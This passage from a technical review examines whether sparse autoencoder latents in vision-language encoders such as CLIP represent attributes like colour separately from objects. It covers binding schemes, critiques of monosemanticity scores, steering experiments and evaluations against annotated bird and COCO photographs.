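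The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying the vectors instead. The tensor product of a colour vector and a shape vector is a table with every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. The tables for all the objects add up, and multiplying the result by **s** returns the colour of the square:

$$(\mathbf r\mathbf s^{\top}+\mathbf b\mathbf c^{\top})\,\mathbf s=\mathbf r,\qquad (\mathbf b\mathbf s^{\top}+\mathbf r\mathbf c^{\top})\,\mathbf s=\mathbf b .$$

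This solves the problem exactly, but the tables are very large. Two vectors of 768 numbers make a table of 589,824, and a third attribute raises that to 453 million. Vector symbolic architectures, the family of methods that Gayler defends, compress the table back to the original length. In the version Gayler uses, the compressed product is the entry-by-entry product of the two vectors. If all entries are 1 or −1, multiplying by **s** again cancels it and leaves the colour, plus some noise from the other objects.

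Multiplying each attribute by its object and adding the products is not always enough to tell objects apart. Gayler gives the example of a little star and a red star. Since little × star + red × star equals (little + red) × star, the result is the same as for one star that is both little and red. Multiplying everything about each object by a tag for that object fixes this, but it requires a way to produce the tags. Gayler computes each tag from the object's description.

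Products also make single attributes harder to find, because the product of "red" and "square" resembles neither factor. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, tested this on simulated scenes. A plain product code ranked all the objects present above all the absent ones in at most 1% of cases. Adding each object's own vector to its product fixed the ranking, but halved the margin by which the right caption beat the swapped one. In codes of this kind, the presence of an object and the pairing of its attributes share a limited vector length, so strengthening one weakens the other. An SAE trained on pure products would also have no "red" direction to find, only combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas add that some combinations may be too rare in the training data for an SAE to learn, and call such hidden features "dark matter".

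A network can also give each object a slot. In the version Wattenberg and Viégas describe, a different matrix transforms each object's vector before the addition, so the swap pair becomes

$$A_1(\mathbf r+\mathbf s)+A_2(\mathbf b+\mathbf c)\quad\text{and}\quad A_1(\mathbf b+\mathbf s)+A_2(\mathbf r+\mathbf c).$$

These vectors differ, but an SAE would probably find two latents for red, one along *A*₁**r** and one along *A*₂**r**, which Wattenberg and Viégas call "echo" features. Each would respond to red on any kind of object, but only in its own slot. The number of slots also limits the number of objects, and the model needs a way to assign objects to slots. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber developed a method for this that repeatedly assigns pixels to groups according to how well the rest of the group predicts them. It recovered the objects well on four of six sets of simple black-and-white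 images, but it works best when given the approximate number of objects.

Adding a location vector to each object doesn't preserve the pairings, even though location seems the natural tag for images, because left + red + square + right + blue + circle is still a sum without pairings. Either the locations have to transform the other vectors, as slots do, or the vectors have to stay separate, as patch tokens do. Keeping them separate means repeating the same computation at every location, which Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber find reasonable for edges but wasteful for something as specialised as a dog's face.

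Tags can also be arbitrary. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence that language models link related words by giving them similar ID vectors. Only the match between two IDs matters, so an SAE applied to one token at a time may find no interpretable features in them.

The table compares these options for three attribute types with 8 values each, vectors of 768 numbers and at most five objects. The last row assumes a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches.

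| Representation | Numbers per image | Latents needed | Keeps the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of attributes | 768 | 24 | no |
| One direction per conjunction | 768 | 512 | yes, with interference |
| Full tensor product | 453 million | 512 | yes |
| Compressed product | 768 | 512 | yes, with noise |
| Five slots in one vector | 768 | 120 | yes, with interference |
| 196 patch tokens | 150,528 | 24, reused for every patch | yes, if each patch holds only its own object |

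### Superposition of conjunctions

The 512 conjunctions would just fit into 768 dimensions at right angles if the encoder stored nothing else. A fourth attribute type with 8 values makes 4,096 conjunctions, and then the directions have to overlap. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√*d*, positive or negative. When *k* features are active, their effects on the reading of an inactive feature partly cancel, and the total is typically about

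$$\sqrt{k/d},\qquad\text{for example}\quad\sqrt{10/768}\approx 0.11 .$$

An active feature gives a reading of about 1, so a threshold of 0.5 usually separates active features from interference. If the interference follows a bell curve, ten active conjunctions cause a false alarm among the 512 in about one image in 300. With six attribute types, there are 262,144 conjunctions and about 1.5 false alarms per image. In a crowded scene with 50 active conjunctions, the interference rises to 0.26, and even the set of 512 produces about a dozen false alarms per image.

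An SAE may do better than this simple reading. Elhage and colleagues connect superposition with compressed sensing, in which a sparse signal can often be recovered from far fewer measurements than it has entries. An SAE restores the pairing if it separates conjunctions that the encoder stored in superposition, but not if it separates only single attributes.

An encoder could also mix the two, adding a small extra vector for each combination to a large sum of attributes. Suppose each attribute vector has length 1, each extra vector has length 0.3, and all of them are at right angles to each other. The vectors for the swap pair then differ, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. An SAE with only attribute latents would still get an excellent reconstruction score, accounting for about 96% of the squared length, even though its code would be the same for both scenes and would lose every pairing.

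CLIP seems to resemble this mixture. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that sums of attribute vectors explain up to 71% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors for scenes with two objects, and sums of object vectors explain up to 84%. After they subtracted the attribute part, a probe could hardly identify attributes but still identified 85% of the objects, down from 96%. The remaining object information doesn't necessarily come from training, since the same subtraction in an untrained encoder reduced the share of objects identified only from 71% to 66%.

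### Does cosine similarity rule out binding?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that CLIP's failures in matching attributes to objects are unavoidable. Their claim covers any model that turns images and captions into vectors of length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity, however the model is trained.

They first require that an image of a car and a ball match "car" and "ball" better than any absent object. They then look for the vector that is as similar as possible to the car and ball vectors and as dissimilar as possible to all the others. If the vectors for all objects sum to roughly zero, this is the sum of the car and ball vectors, scaled to length 1. They also require that images of the same object in different colours be more alike than images of different objects. The vector for a red car is then the car vector plus a small change, which should point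 towards the text vector for "red". They make what they call a "strong assumption" that this change is exactly a multiple of that text vector. Under this assumption, a red car with a black ball gets the same vector as a black car with a red ball.

The algebra repeats the swap-pair derivation, so the argument depends on the requirements forcing the vectors to be sums, which they don't. The first requirement is an inequality, and many vectors besides the optimal one satisfy it. For example, the encoder could tilt the summed vector slightly towards an unused direction for one scene of the swap pair, and slightly away from it for the other. All single-object scores would shrink by the same factor, so their ranking would stay the same. With a tilt of 0.1, the two scenes have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and if the captions tilt in the same way, the correct caption scores 0.02 higher than the wrong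 one. Kang and colleagues require only that the similarity be below 1.

The strong assumption, that red changes a car and a ball in exactly the same way, is the bigger problem because this is additivity, the property in dispute. Kang and colleagues tested what happens when random noise disturbs this pattern and found that the similarity of swapped scenes stays approximately 1. But the mixed code above also has a similarity close to 1, and it still preserves which attribute belongs to which object.

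They make a related argument about space. An image that shares the location of its objects with a second image and their left-right relation with a third should resemble both. Their optimisation makes the spatial parts of the second and third images exact opposites, and no vector can resemble two opposites. But the requirements don't force those parts to be opposites. If they were at right angles, a vector halfway between them would have a similarity of 0.71 to each.

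Lo proves that a joint embedding can rank objects correctly and also prefer every true caption to its swapped version. The result holds for scenes with up to half as many objects as the embedding space has dimensions, which is 256 objects for a CLIP model with 512 dimensions. Lo places each caption's vector in a region that ranks the objects correctly, then gives the matching image the same vector, so their similarity is 1 and any other caption scores lower. But this construction is a lookup table, and it doesn't show that a network could learn such an arrangement or extend it to new scenes.

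Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes and tested them on scenes made entirely of attribute combinations not seen in training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they reliably recognised the rest. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. The models also recognised single attributes, so one vector can support recognition of both whole objects and their separate attributes. A formula that multiplies attribute vectors predicted the successful models' vectors well, while a purely additive formula failed to capture the objects. The main experiments used symbolic descriptions instead of pictures, but a version trained on pixels gave similar results.

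If binding is possible, CLIP's training may explain why CLIP fails at it. Contrastive training rewards a model for separating a caption from its swapped version only when the two compete in the same comparison. Lo proves that ignoring the pairing raises the loss by at most log 2 times the frequency of such comparisons, plus a term that is tiny when other captions are easy to tell apart. If one comparison in a thousand includes a swapped caption, this product is 0.0007, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing. Another of Lo's theorems limits how far apart the embeddings of swapped captions can be if both must stay close to that of a neutral list of the same words. In 18 trained models, the distance was about 25 to 35% of that limit, so the geometry left room for better binding.

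CLIP's vectors also contain information about pairings that a sum of attributes would lose. The 2025 study *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports that linear probes can recover which attribute belongs to which object from the image vectors and from the text vectors separately, and that applying a linear map to the text vectors improves matching between images and text. Neither result would be possible if scenes with swapped attributes had identical vectors.

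Summing can still hurt retrieval in practice. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) found that CLIP's text vectors for single phrases such as "large red rubber sphere" were nearly perfect for retrieving attributes. Averaging several of these vectors into one query gave a Recall@10 of 0.094, compared with 0.230 for ordinary CLIP. Recall@10 measures how well the top ten results cover the right images. Some of this loss may be unrelated to pairing attributes with objects, since each phrase had already combined its own attributes.

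Kang and colleagues propose a method that keeps the vectors separate. It compares every text token with every patch token and trains a small network to score the resulting grid. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 62.6%. Fine-tuning CLIP itself on the same data gave 25.5%, so the extra training data alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of the gain came from fixed codes that the method inserts for words such as "above". Without them, accuracy was 48.6%. Results on attributes were mixed. Accuracy rose from 63% to 94% on one colour test and from 20% to 31% on another, where guessing gives 25%, but didn't improve on a third.

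## Attribute latents found by inspection and steering

An SAE trained on a real encoder could learn a latent for "red", latents for "red car" and "red bus", or all three. Most researchers have studied this by training an SAE and inspecting the images that activate its latents. They have reported latents for colours, textures and markings, and a few that involve number. The labels often leave it unclear whether a latent stands for an attribute alone or for an attribute combined with an object.

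### Latents that researchers have named

Some of the clearest examples come from photographs of birds. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on patch tokens from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder, using images from ImageNet. To find a latent, a user selects image patches, such as those covering a blue jay's wing. The program adds up each latent's activations over those patches, picks the strongest latents, and shows the images that activate them most. Stevens and colleagues used this method to find latents that they labelled "blue feathers", "yellow feathers" and "red feathers", and another for the black necklace marking on a Canada warbler's chest.

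These labels combine a colour with a body part. The "blue feathers" latent might represent blue in general and have been found on a bird only because the user was looking at birds, or it might stay off for a blue car. The bird photographs don't show which is true. Stevens and colleagues also chose the SAE's sparsity penalty by inspecting the latents it produced, so they selected the dictionary partly for how interpretable it looked.

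In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the single vector that CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2 each produce for a whole image or caption. They give "red" and "two women" as typical of the latents with the highest average activation. "Red" names only an attribute, while "two women" combines a number with a kind. Their summary of the work also mentions "red bus", a combination, and "wooden texture", an attribute, as meanings that link image latents with text latents.

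The most active latents are reproducible. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 latents on the same SigLIP 2 vectors. The 512 most active latents, which accounted for about 99% of all activation, matched across runs with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.16 for the whole dictionary. A reproducible "red" latent is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, though it could still represent a common combination of colour and object. Almost all the activation came from latents that fire only for images or only for text, so a "red" latent found in photographs will usually not activate for the word "red" in a caption.

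*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, automates the slow work of inspecting latents by hand. Their SAE has 131,072 latents and reads layer 25 of the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT. For each of 5,000 latents, they took the five images that activated it most strongly and blacked out everything but the most active patches. A larger vision-language model then described what the visible regions had in common, and a language model sorted each description into exactly one of six categories: scene, object, part, material, texture or colour.

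The categories are loose. The example for colour, "bright glowing and fiery color", sounds like an attribute, but the examples for texture and material are "written words or phrase" and "cooked meat". Each description gets only one category, so a description such as "red cars" has to count as either an object or a colour.

Zhang and colleagues checked the labels by measuring how well a latent's active patches overlapped with the region that a segmentation program found for the label. Scores could range from 0 to 1, and random images scored about 0.01 or less. The researchers also asked GPT-4o and human experts whether the label fitted the active region.

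| Category | Overlap | Labels GPT-4o accepted | Labels people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.19 | 84% | 85% |
| Material | 0.39 | 100% | 95% |
| Texture | 0.21 | 85% | 80% |
| Colour | 0.10 | 92% | 60% |

Colour scored lowest on overlap, and GPT-4o and people disagreed most about it. The segmentation program may well have caused part of the low overlap, because it detects objects and "fiery color" is not an object. The human figures are also rough, with only 120 judgements across all six categories.

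Zhang and colleagues also found latents for colour, shape and structure that fire strongly on most images. There are so many that they skipped some of the most active ones when looking for other latents in an image. These may represent colour broadly, but a latent for one particular colour should stay off in most photographs.

None of the latents named in these studies stands for an object's position. Latents for relations between objects need different tests.

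### Why the top images can mislead

A latent that fires on 1% of ImageNet fires on about 12,000 photographs, and a grid of the top 16 shows one in 750 of them. If the latent has an activation of 10 on red sports cars and 3 on every other red thing, the grid contains only red sports cars, and the obvious label is "red sports car", even though the latent responds to red on any object. The grid also doesn't show when a latent labelled "red" stays off for red sofas.

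The choice of images makes this worse because ImageNet photographs usually have one dominant object, so a colour in the top images nearly always comes with an object that fills much of the frame. Zhang and colleagues ranked images by a latent's average activation over all 576 patches. This favours large objects even more, so a small red cup in the corner of a kitchen would rarely make the top five.

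Stevens and colleagues had a related problem with DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions. They were looking for a "Brazil" latent like one they had found in CLIP, and one candidate fired on their Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so they rejected the label. They would probably have kept it if they had looked only at the Brazilian pictures.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured how much a latent's top images reveal about it. They paired test images that an encoder represents similarly but that activate the latent very differently. A language model saw evidence about the latent and picked the image it expected to have the higher activation, where guessing gives 50%. For SigLIP 2 and bird photographs, it was right 61.0% of the time after seeing the top images, and 67.9% when images with low activation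 were added. On ImageNet, where the categories differ more, the top images alone gave 71.8%.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to different latents often firing in the same places. One latent may represent whether a pattern is present and another how dense it is, and both have nearly the same top images. Colour and texture can overlap in the same way. However, the benchmark leaves out latents that fire on more than 0.1% of images. This probably excludes any general latent for a common colour, so the percentages apply to rarer and more specific latents.

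### The monosemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* replaces the grid of top images with a score that uses every image in a large set, weighted by activation. The calculation for one latent has four steps:

1. A separate image encoder (DINOv2) turns each image into a vector, and the cosine similarity *s*ₙₘ measures how alike images *n* and *m* are.
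2. The latent's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, giving *a*ₙ for image *n*.
3. Each pair of images gets the weight *a*ₙ*a*ₘ, which is large only if both images activate the latent strongly.
4. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}a_n a_m}.$$

The score doesn't depend on why the images look alike. Suppose that two red cars have a similarity of 0.8, two cars of different colours 0.7, and two red things of different kinds 0.1. Three ideal latents, each equally active on everything that fits its label, would then score as follows, with ten equally common colours and ten equally common kinds:

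| Latent | Pairs of images it brings together | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | all red cars | 0.80 |
| Car | one pair in ten has the same colour | 0.71 |
| Red | one pair in ten has the same kind | 0.17 |

The similarity values are invented, but the ranking holds whenever objects of the same kind look more alike than objects of the same colour. The conjunction latent scores highest because its images match in both kind and colour. The latent for red scores lowest, even though it behaves as an attribute latent should. Neither a high nor a low score therefore shows whether a latent is independent of the object.

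People compared image sets from two latents and chose the set more focused on a single concept. Their choices matched the score 57% of the time when the two latents had almost equal scores and 100% of the time when the scores were furthest apart. This agreement doesn't show that the score picks out attribute latents, because a set of red cars also looks more focused to a person than a set of assorted red things.

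In CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01 at every layer tested. The best latent of a Matryoshka SAE scored at least 0.82 with the same number of units and reached 1.00 with 64 times as many. A perfect score may mean little, though, because if a latent fires on only two nearly identical photographs, only one pair has any weight and the score is close to 1. Across all latents, scores rose until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer, then fell.

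Part of the gap between neurons and latents may also come from the rescaling. Most neurons have some activation on every image, so after rescaling even an ordinary image can have a weight near the middle of the range. The score then approaches the average similarity of all images, even if the neuron's top images are coherent. An SAE latent avoids this because it is exactly zero on most images. *Line of Sight* (2025) used human raters instead of this score. It found that both neurons and SAE latents in LLaVA-NeXT were highly interpretable, and the latents only slightly more so. The studies examined different models, but the contrast suggests that the score exaggerates the difference.

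Scores also rose as the limit on active latents became stricter. Strict sparsity may separate concepts better, but it could also raise scores by pushing an SAE towards conjunctions, which score higher. Reconstruction became worse as the limit tightened, with the SAE explaining 74.9% of the variance at a limit of 50 active latents and 31.3% at a limit of one.

### Steering

Steering tests what a latent does instead of what activates it. The usual method, called clamping, sets the latent to a chosen value α, whatever its activation was. If the latent has activation *a*ᵢ at patch *i* and decoder direction **d**, the reconstructed vector changes from **v̂**ᵢ to

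$$\hat{\mathbf v}_i+(\alpha-a_i)\,\mathbf d .$$

Most experiments clamp the latent to the same value at every patch, so clamping "red" would put red on the cup, the plate and the table alike. If the model then described everything as red, the result would not be evidence about binding, because the experimenter had removed all information about where the red was.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* clamps latents in LLaVA, using an SAE trained on patch tokens from layer 22 of its CLIP encoder. When LLaVA was given a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" latent first brought a pencil's attributes into the poem and then the pencil itself. Lowering a "knife" latent on a photograph of a cutting board made LLaVA mistake the knives for wooden utensils and then leave them out, while it still described the board and the strawberries.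 In a test of 100 latents, raising a latent brought its concept into the answer 48.7% of the time. Lowering one removed the concept 64.4% of the time, and LLaVA still described unrelated images correctly in 81.4% of cases. These percentages don't separate attributes from objects.

The knife example shows that steering can affect one kind of object in a scene without affecting the others. However, the objects differ in kind, so the steering doesn't require the "knife" latent to distinguish one knife from another. Steering an attribute of only one object is harder because several objects can share that attribute.

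A latent's effect can also be broader than its label. A latent for golden retrievers could prompt LLaVA to mention any dog. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on LLaVA-NeXT, a latent that fired on pictures of chairs led to a story about a chairman. They also clamped 100 object latents, one at a time, while showing the model a white image and asking what it saw. Only 11 changed the answer, so finding no effect for an attribute latent in such a test would be weak evidence against its label.

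Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use this kind of test to label latents. They steer a latent in the vision encoder while the model receives an empty image, then ask the language model what it sees. Larger language models gave better explanations, and combining steering with the images that most activate the latent worked best. The method could help to tell attributes from conjunctions, because "red" would suggest an attribute and "a red car" a conjunction. But because the image is empty, the method can't show which object an attribute belongs to.

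In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set each of thousands of latents in turn to a high value at every patch and recorded how CLIP's match between the image and 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes in the words' probabilities. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto *n* words, the score is about 1/*n*, so their threshold of 0.10 corresponds to roughly ten words. Of 12,000 latents at layer 11, 1,322 passed, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability onto one word, as a "dragon" latent did. The score measures how narrow the effect is, not what kind of concept it involves. A latent that promoted only "carrot" and "organization" would pass easily, and so would one for red sports cars that promoted only "Ferrari".

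Joseph and colleagues did steer an attribute in another experiment, using photographs of celebrities' faces. Hair colour and gender are correlated in these photographs, which can mislead a classifier. They found latents that were more active on average for blond people and set them to zero. Accuracy at classifying gender in the worst-performing group rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, while switching off neurons chosen in the same way raised it much less, if at all. This suggests that the SAE separates blond hair from gender, but the evidence is limited because the selection may also have picked up latents for other things that are more common among blond people, and each photograph shows only one face.

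The bird experiments are the most direct tests of colour. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed the "blue feathers" latent on a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing "red feathers" changed it from purple finch to field sparrow. The colour latents affect the classification in the expected way, but the classifier could only output one of 200 bird species, so it couldn't reveal an effect on anything except birds.

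Gu and colleagues turned the altered patch tokens back into a picture to show the effect. For one latent, the top images suggested pale tail feathers, a raised tail or a bird in flight. Raising the latent made the tail whiter, which suggests it represents colour. They changed only the patches where the latent was already most active, so they partly chose where the change appeared. The method is also imprecise, since steering a patch latent moved it in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

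| Experiment | Attribute steered | Several objects | Where the change landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feather colours, Stevens and colleagues | yes | no, one bird | measured only as a change of species |
| "Car" latent in DINOv2, Stevens and colleagues | no | yes | every car, and a van |
| "Knife" latent in LLaVA, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* | no | yes | the knives, not the other objects |
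| Blond hair in CLIP, Joseph and colleagues | yes | no, one face | measured only as a change in gender classification |
| White tail feathers, Gu and colleagues | yes | no, one bird | the tail, where the latent was already active |
| Empty image, Ferrando and colleagues | latents in general | no | no object for it to land on |

None of these experiments tested which of several objects takes on a steered attribute. The "car" experiment comes closest, but Stevens and colleagues suppressed the latent at every patch, so the change affected all the cars. A proper test would use two objects of the same colour, such as a white cup and a white plate. The experimenter would raise "red" only at the cup's patches and then ask the model for the colour of each object. If the model also called the plate red, the later layers would have spread the colour beyond the cup. Repeating the test with "red" raised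 only at the plate's patches would show whether the colour follows the patches or goes to the same object each time.

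## Tests with annotated attributes and single-attribute edits

When researchers inspect or steer a latent, they start with the latent and look for a label, so they can't count the red things that a "red" latent misses. Annotated photographs let them start with the attribute instead. People first record which photographs show the attribute, and researchers then search the dictionary for latents that fire on those photographs and no others.

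Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They matched latents to attributes, and also edited photographs to change a single attribute and checked whether its matched latents switched on or off.

### Matching latents to attributes

Their attributes come from CUB, a set of bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as brown upperparts or a striped breast. They also used COCO, a set of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object but not for attributes. They trained separate SAEs on each set, using summary tokens from the Large version of CLIP and a small version of DINOv2. The dictionaries had between 128 and 4,096 latents, and the largest was a sixteenth the size of the biggest SAE described earlier. Most of the SAEs used K = 32, the average number of attributes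 in a CUB photograph.

A latent counts as on if its activation is above zero. Its precision P is the share of photographs it fires on that have the attribute, and its recall R is the share of photographs with the attribute that it fires on. The F-score combines the two:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. With β = 0.5, precision counts for more.

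The simplest matching gives each attribute the one latent with the highest F₁. Because of feature splitting, an attribute may need several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also build groups of up to three:

1. Choose the latent with the highest F-score for the attribute.
2. Cross off the photographs that this latent covers.
3. Choose the latent with the highest F-score for the photographs that remain, and count the group as on whenever any of its latents is on.
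4. Repeat until the group has three latents or its F₁ stops rising.

They recommend β = 0.5 for choosing latents. A small invented example shows what this favours. Photographs 1 to 4 show birds with striped bellies, 5 to 7 show striped backs with the belly hidden, and 8 to 12 show plain bellies. The dictionary has four relevant latents:

| Latent | Photographs it fires on | F₁ | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
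| Stripes anywhere | 1–7 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Visible belly | 1–4, 8–12 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Sparrow with a striped belly | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Warbler with a striped belly | 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

One-to-one matching chooses "stripes anywhere". The group method with β = 0.5 starts with the sparrow latent (or the warbler latent, which ties with it), crosses off photographs 1 and 2, and then adds the warbler latent. The two latents together fire on exactly photographs 1 to 4, which gives an F₁ of 1.

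The group with the perfect score therefore consists of two conjunction latents, each limited to one kind of bird. The two latents that separate the pattern from the body part can't form a useful group, because "stripes or belly" is true of all twelve photographs and has an F₁ of 0.5. Klotz and colleagues motivate their groups with this case, a striped belly split into one latent for stripes and one for the belly. But joining latents by OR can't express "striped and on the belly". OR suits an attribute that the SAE has split into cases, such as red fruit and red vehicles.

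Combining the latents with AND would work in the example only because the birds with striped backs have hidden bellies. A bird seen from the side may show both a striped back and a plain belly, and then both latents are on. This is the binding problem again, but between parts of one bird instead of separate objects.

### Editing a single attribute

A latent can match an attribute without responding to it. If most of the yellow birds in a collection are goldfinches, a "goldfinch" latent will match "yellow belly" fairly well. The edited photographs are meant to expose such latents. When a crow is edited to have a yellow belly, a latent for yellow should switch on and a latent for goldfinches should stay off.

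Klotz and colleagues made the edits with Flux2, an image generator. For the bird set, synCUB, they gave it a photograph to edit, a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and instructions to keep the bird, pose and background the same. One edit changes a solid breast to a spotted one. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 of 3,063 pairs remained, covering 43 attributes. Some errors probably remain, since reviewers in a blind recheck rejected about 11% of the pairs that the classifier had passed.

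In the other set, synCOCO, the generator erased every instance of one kind of object, such as all the umbrellas, from each photograph. This was harder to do cleanly, and only 2,534 of 9,000 pairs were kept, all of them checked by a person.

The perturbation score measures how the matched latents respond. When an edit adds an attribute, the group matched to it scores +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if it doesn't change. The average over all pairs is Δ_add. The same calculation for the group matched to the attribute that the edit removes gives Δ_rem, which should be negative. The score is

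$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Its maximum is 2 on synCUB, where each edit replaces one attribute with another, and 1 on synCOCO, where edits only remove attributes. Because latents count only as on or off, a latent that stays on but fires half as strongly after the edit contributes nothing.

### Dictionary size

Larger dictionaries match better by chance because they offer more latents to choose from. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The table shows how the CLIP results changed with dictionary size. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

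| SAE | Best match on CUB | Response to edits, synCUB | Response to edits, synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 512 latents | follows the match | falls beyond about 1,000 latents |
| Matryoshka | 256 latents | follows the match | best at 2,048 latents, but low overall |
| TopK | 2,048 latents | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,000 latents |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 latents | roughly level | falls only at 4,096 latents |

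In the TopK SAEs, latents from larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. This is likely because larger dictionaries have more latents for particular kinds of bird, which predict attributes in ordinary photographs but don't respond when a different bird is edited to have the attribute.

Overfitting may also contribute, because CUB has only about 6,000 training photographs. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, reconstruction of new bird photographs worsened as the dictionary grew. On COCO, the response to edits declined for three of the four edit types even though reconstruction kept improving with dictionary size, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the declines were mostly milder, and Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes.

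Groups of latents matched better than single latents throughout, and most of the benefit came with the first three latents. The selection method also mattered. On COCO, groups of up to ten latents scored 0.34 above the untrained baseline for Matryoshka SAEs with 256 latents and 0.40 above it for those with 2,048. Taking the ten best individual latents instead gave gains of 0.08 and 0.16.

For CLIP, every SAE scored well below a supervised probe trained on the original vectors, so the vectors contain attribute information that small groups of latents don't recover. Part of the gap may come from the matching rule, because latents joined by OR can only add cases, while a probe can also use evidence against an attribute.

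Matches were better for COCO's objects than for CUB's attributes. Klotz and colleagues say this is because COCO has fewer and more distinct categories. Tests on patch tokens have also focused mostly on objects. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compared latents from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, with labelled regions in photographs of scenes. At least one latent reached an average precision of 0.3 for 26% of the classes, compared with 8% for principal component analysis. The classes were things like "person" and "toilet", so the result is about object latents.

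### Scores that use no attribute labels

Annotations are expensive, and most studies of vision SAEs use scores that don't need them. Klotz and colleagues checked some common scores by comparing trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Their own matching and perturbation scores were clearly lower for both controls, and the perturbation score was almost zero. The monosemanticity score, which measures how alike a latent's activating images are, barely changed. A measure of how well the SAE preserves each image's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which does use labels, failed this check on the birds but not on COCO.

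The check is a little unfair as a test of the monosemanticity score, which is meant for individual latents. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over the whole dictionary, where a minority of very coherent latents could easily go unnoticed. But people would naturally use the average to compare two SAEs, and it seems a poor guide for that.

The encoder used to compare the images also affects this score. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found an average cosine similarity between images of 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, so scores computed with CLIP are higher overall. They propose comparing images by their active latents instead. The similarity of two images is the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either, and a latent's score is the average similarity between the images that activate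 it.

This removes the outside encoder but still puts attribute latents at a disadvantage. Suppose each image has ten active latents. Two red things of different kinds might share only the "red" latent, for a similarity of 1/19, or 0.05. Two cars might share five, including latents for wheels and roads, for a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33. The "car" latent would score much higher than the "red" one, even if they were equally pure.

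In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked whether such scores at least agree with one another. They trained 27 SAEs on patch tokens, covering three SAE designs, three encoders and three image collections. They also adapted a test used on language models, in which one program describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where it will fire. In their version, a captioning model describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid over an image. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images and guesses the latent's concept, then predicts activations for ten more images from their captions. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In a small survey covering two latents and 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13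 to 0.87).

Across the 27 SAEs, this score did not correlate strongly with any other score, including the monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single score computed without reference labels is enough to establish interpretability.

The conclusion is probably right, but most of these SAEs were hardly sparse, which weakens the evidence. The ReLU SAEs kept about half of their 12,288 latents active on each patch, and the TopK SAEs kept about a fifth. Only the third design, based on an algorithm called matching pursuit, was sparse, with about 100 active latents.

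The other detail is that they calculated the monosemanticity score by dividing by the number of image pairs, not by the pairs' total weight as in the formula given earlier. A latent that fires on 1% of images can then score at most about 0.0001, however alike those images are. The matching-pursuit SAEs therefore had very low monosemanticity scores almost by construction but did well on the prediction test, which could hide a real correlation between the two. However, the published figures for the nine matching-pursuit SAEs alone still give a correlation of only about 0.02, although those nine also differ in encoder and image collection.

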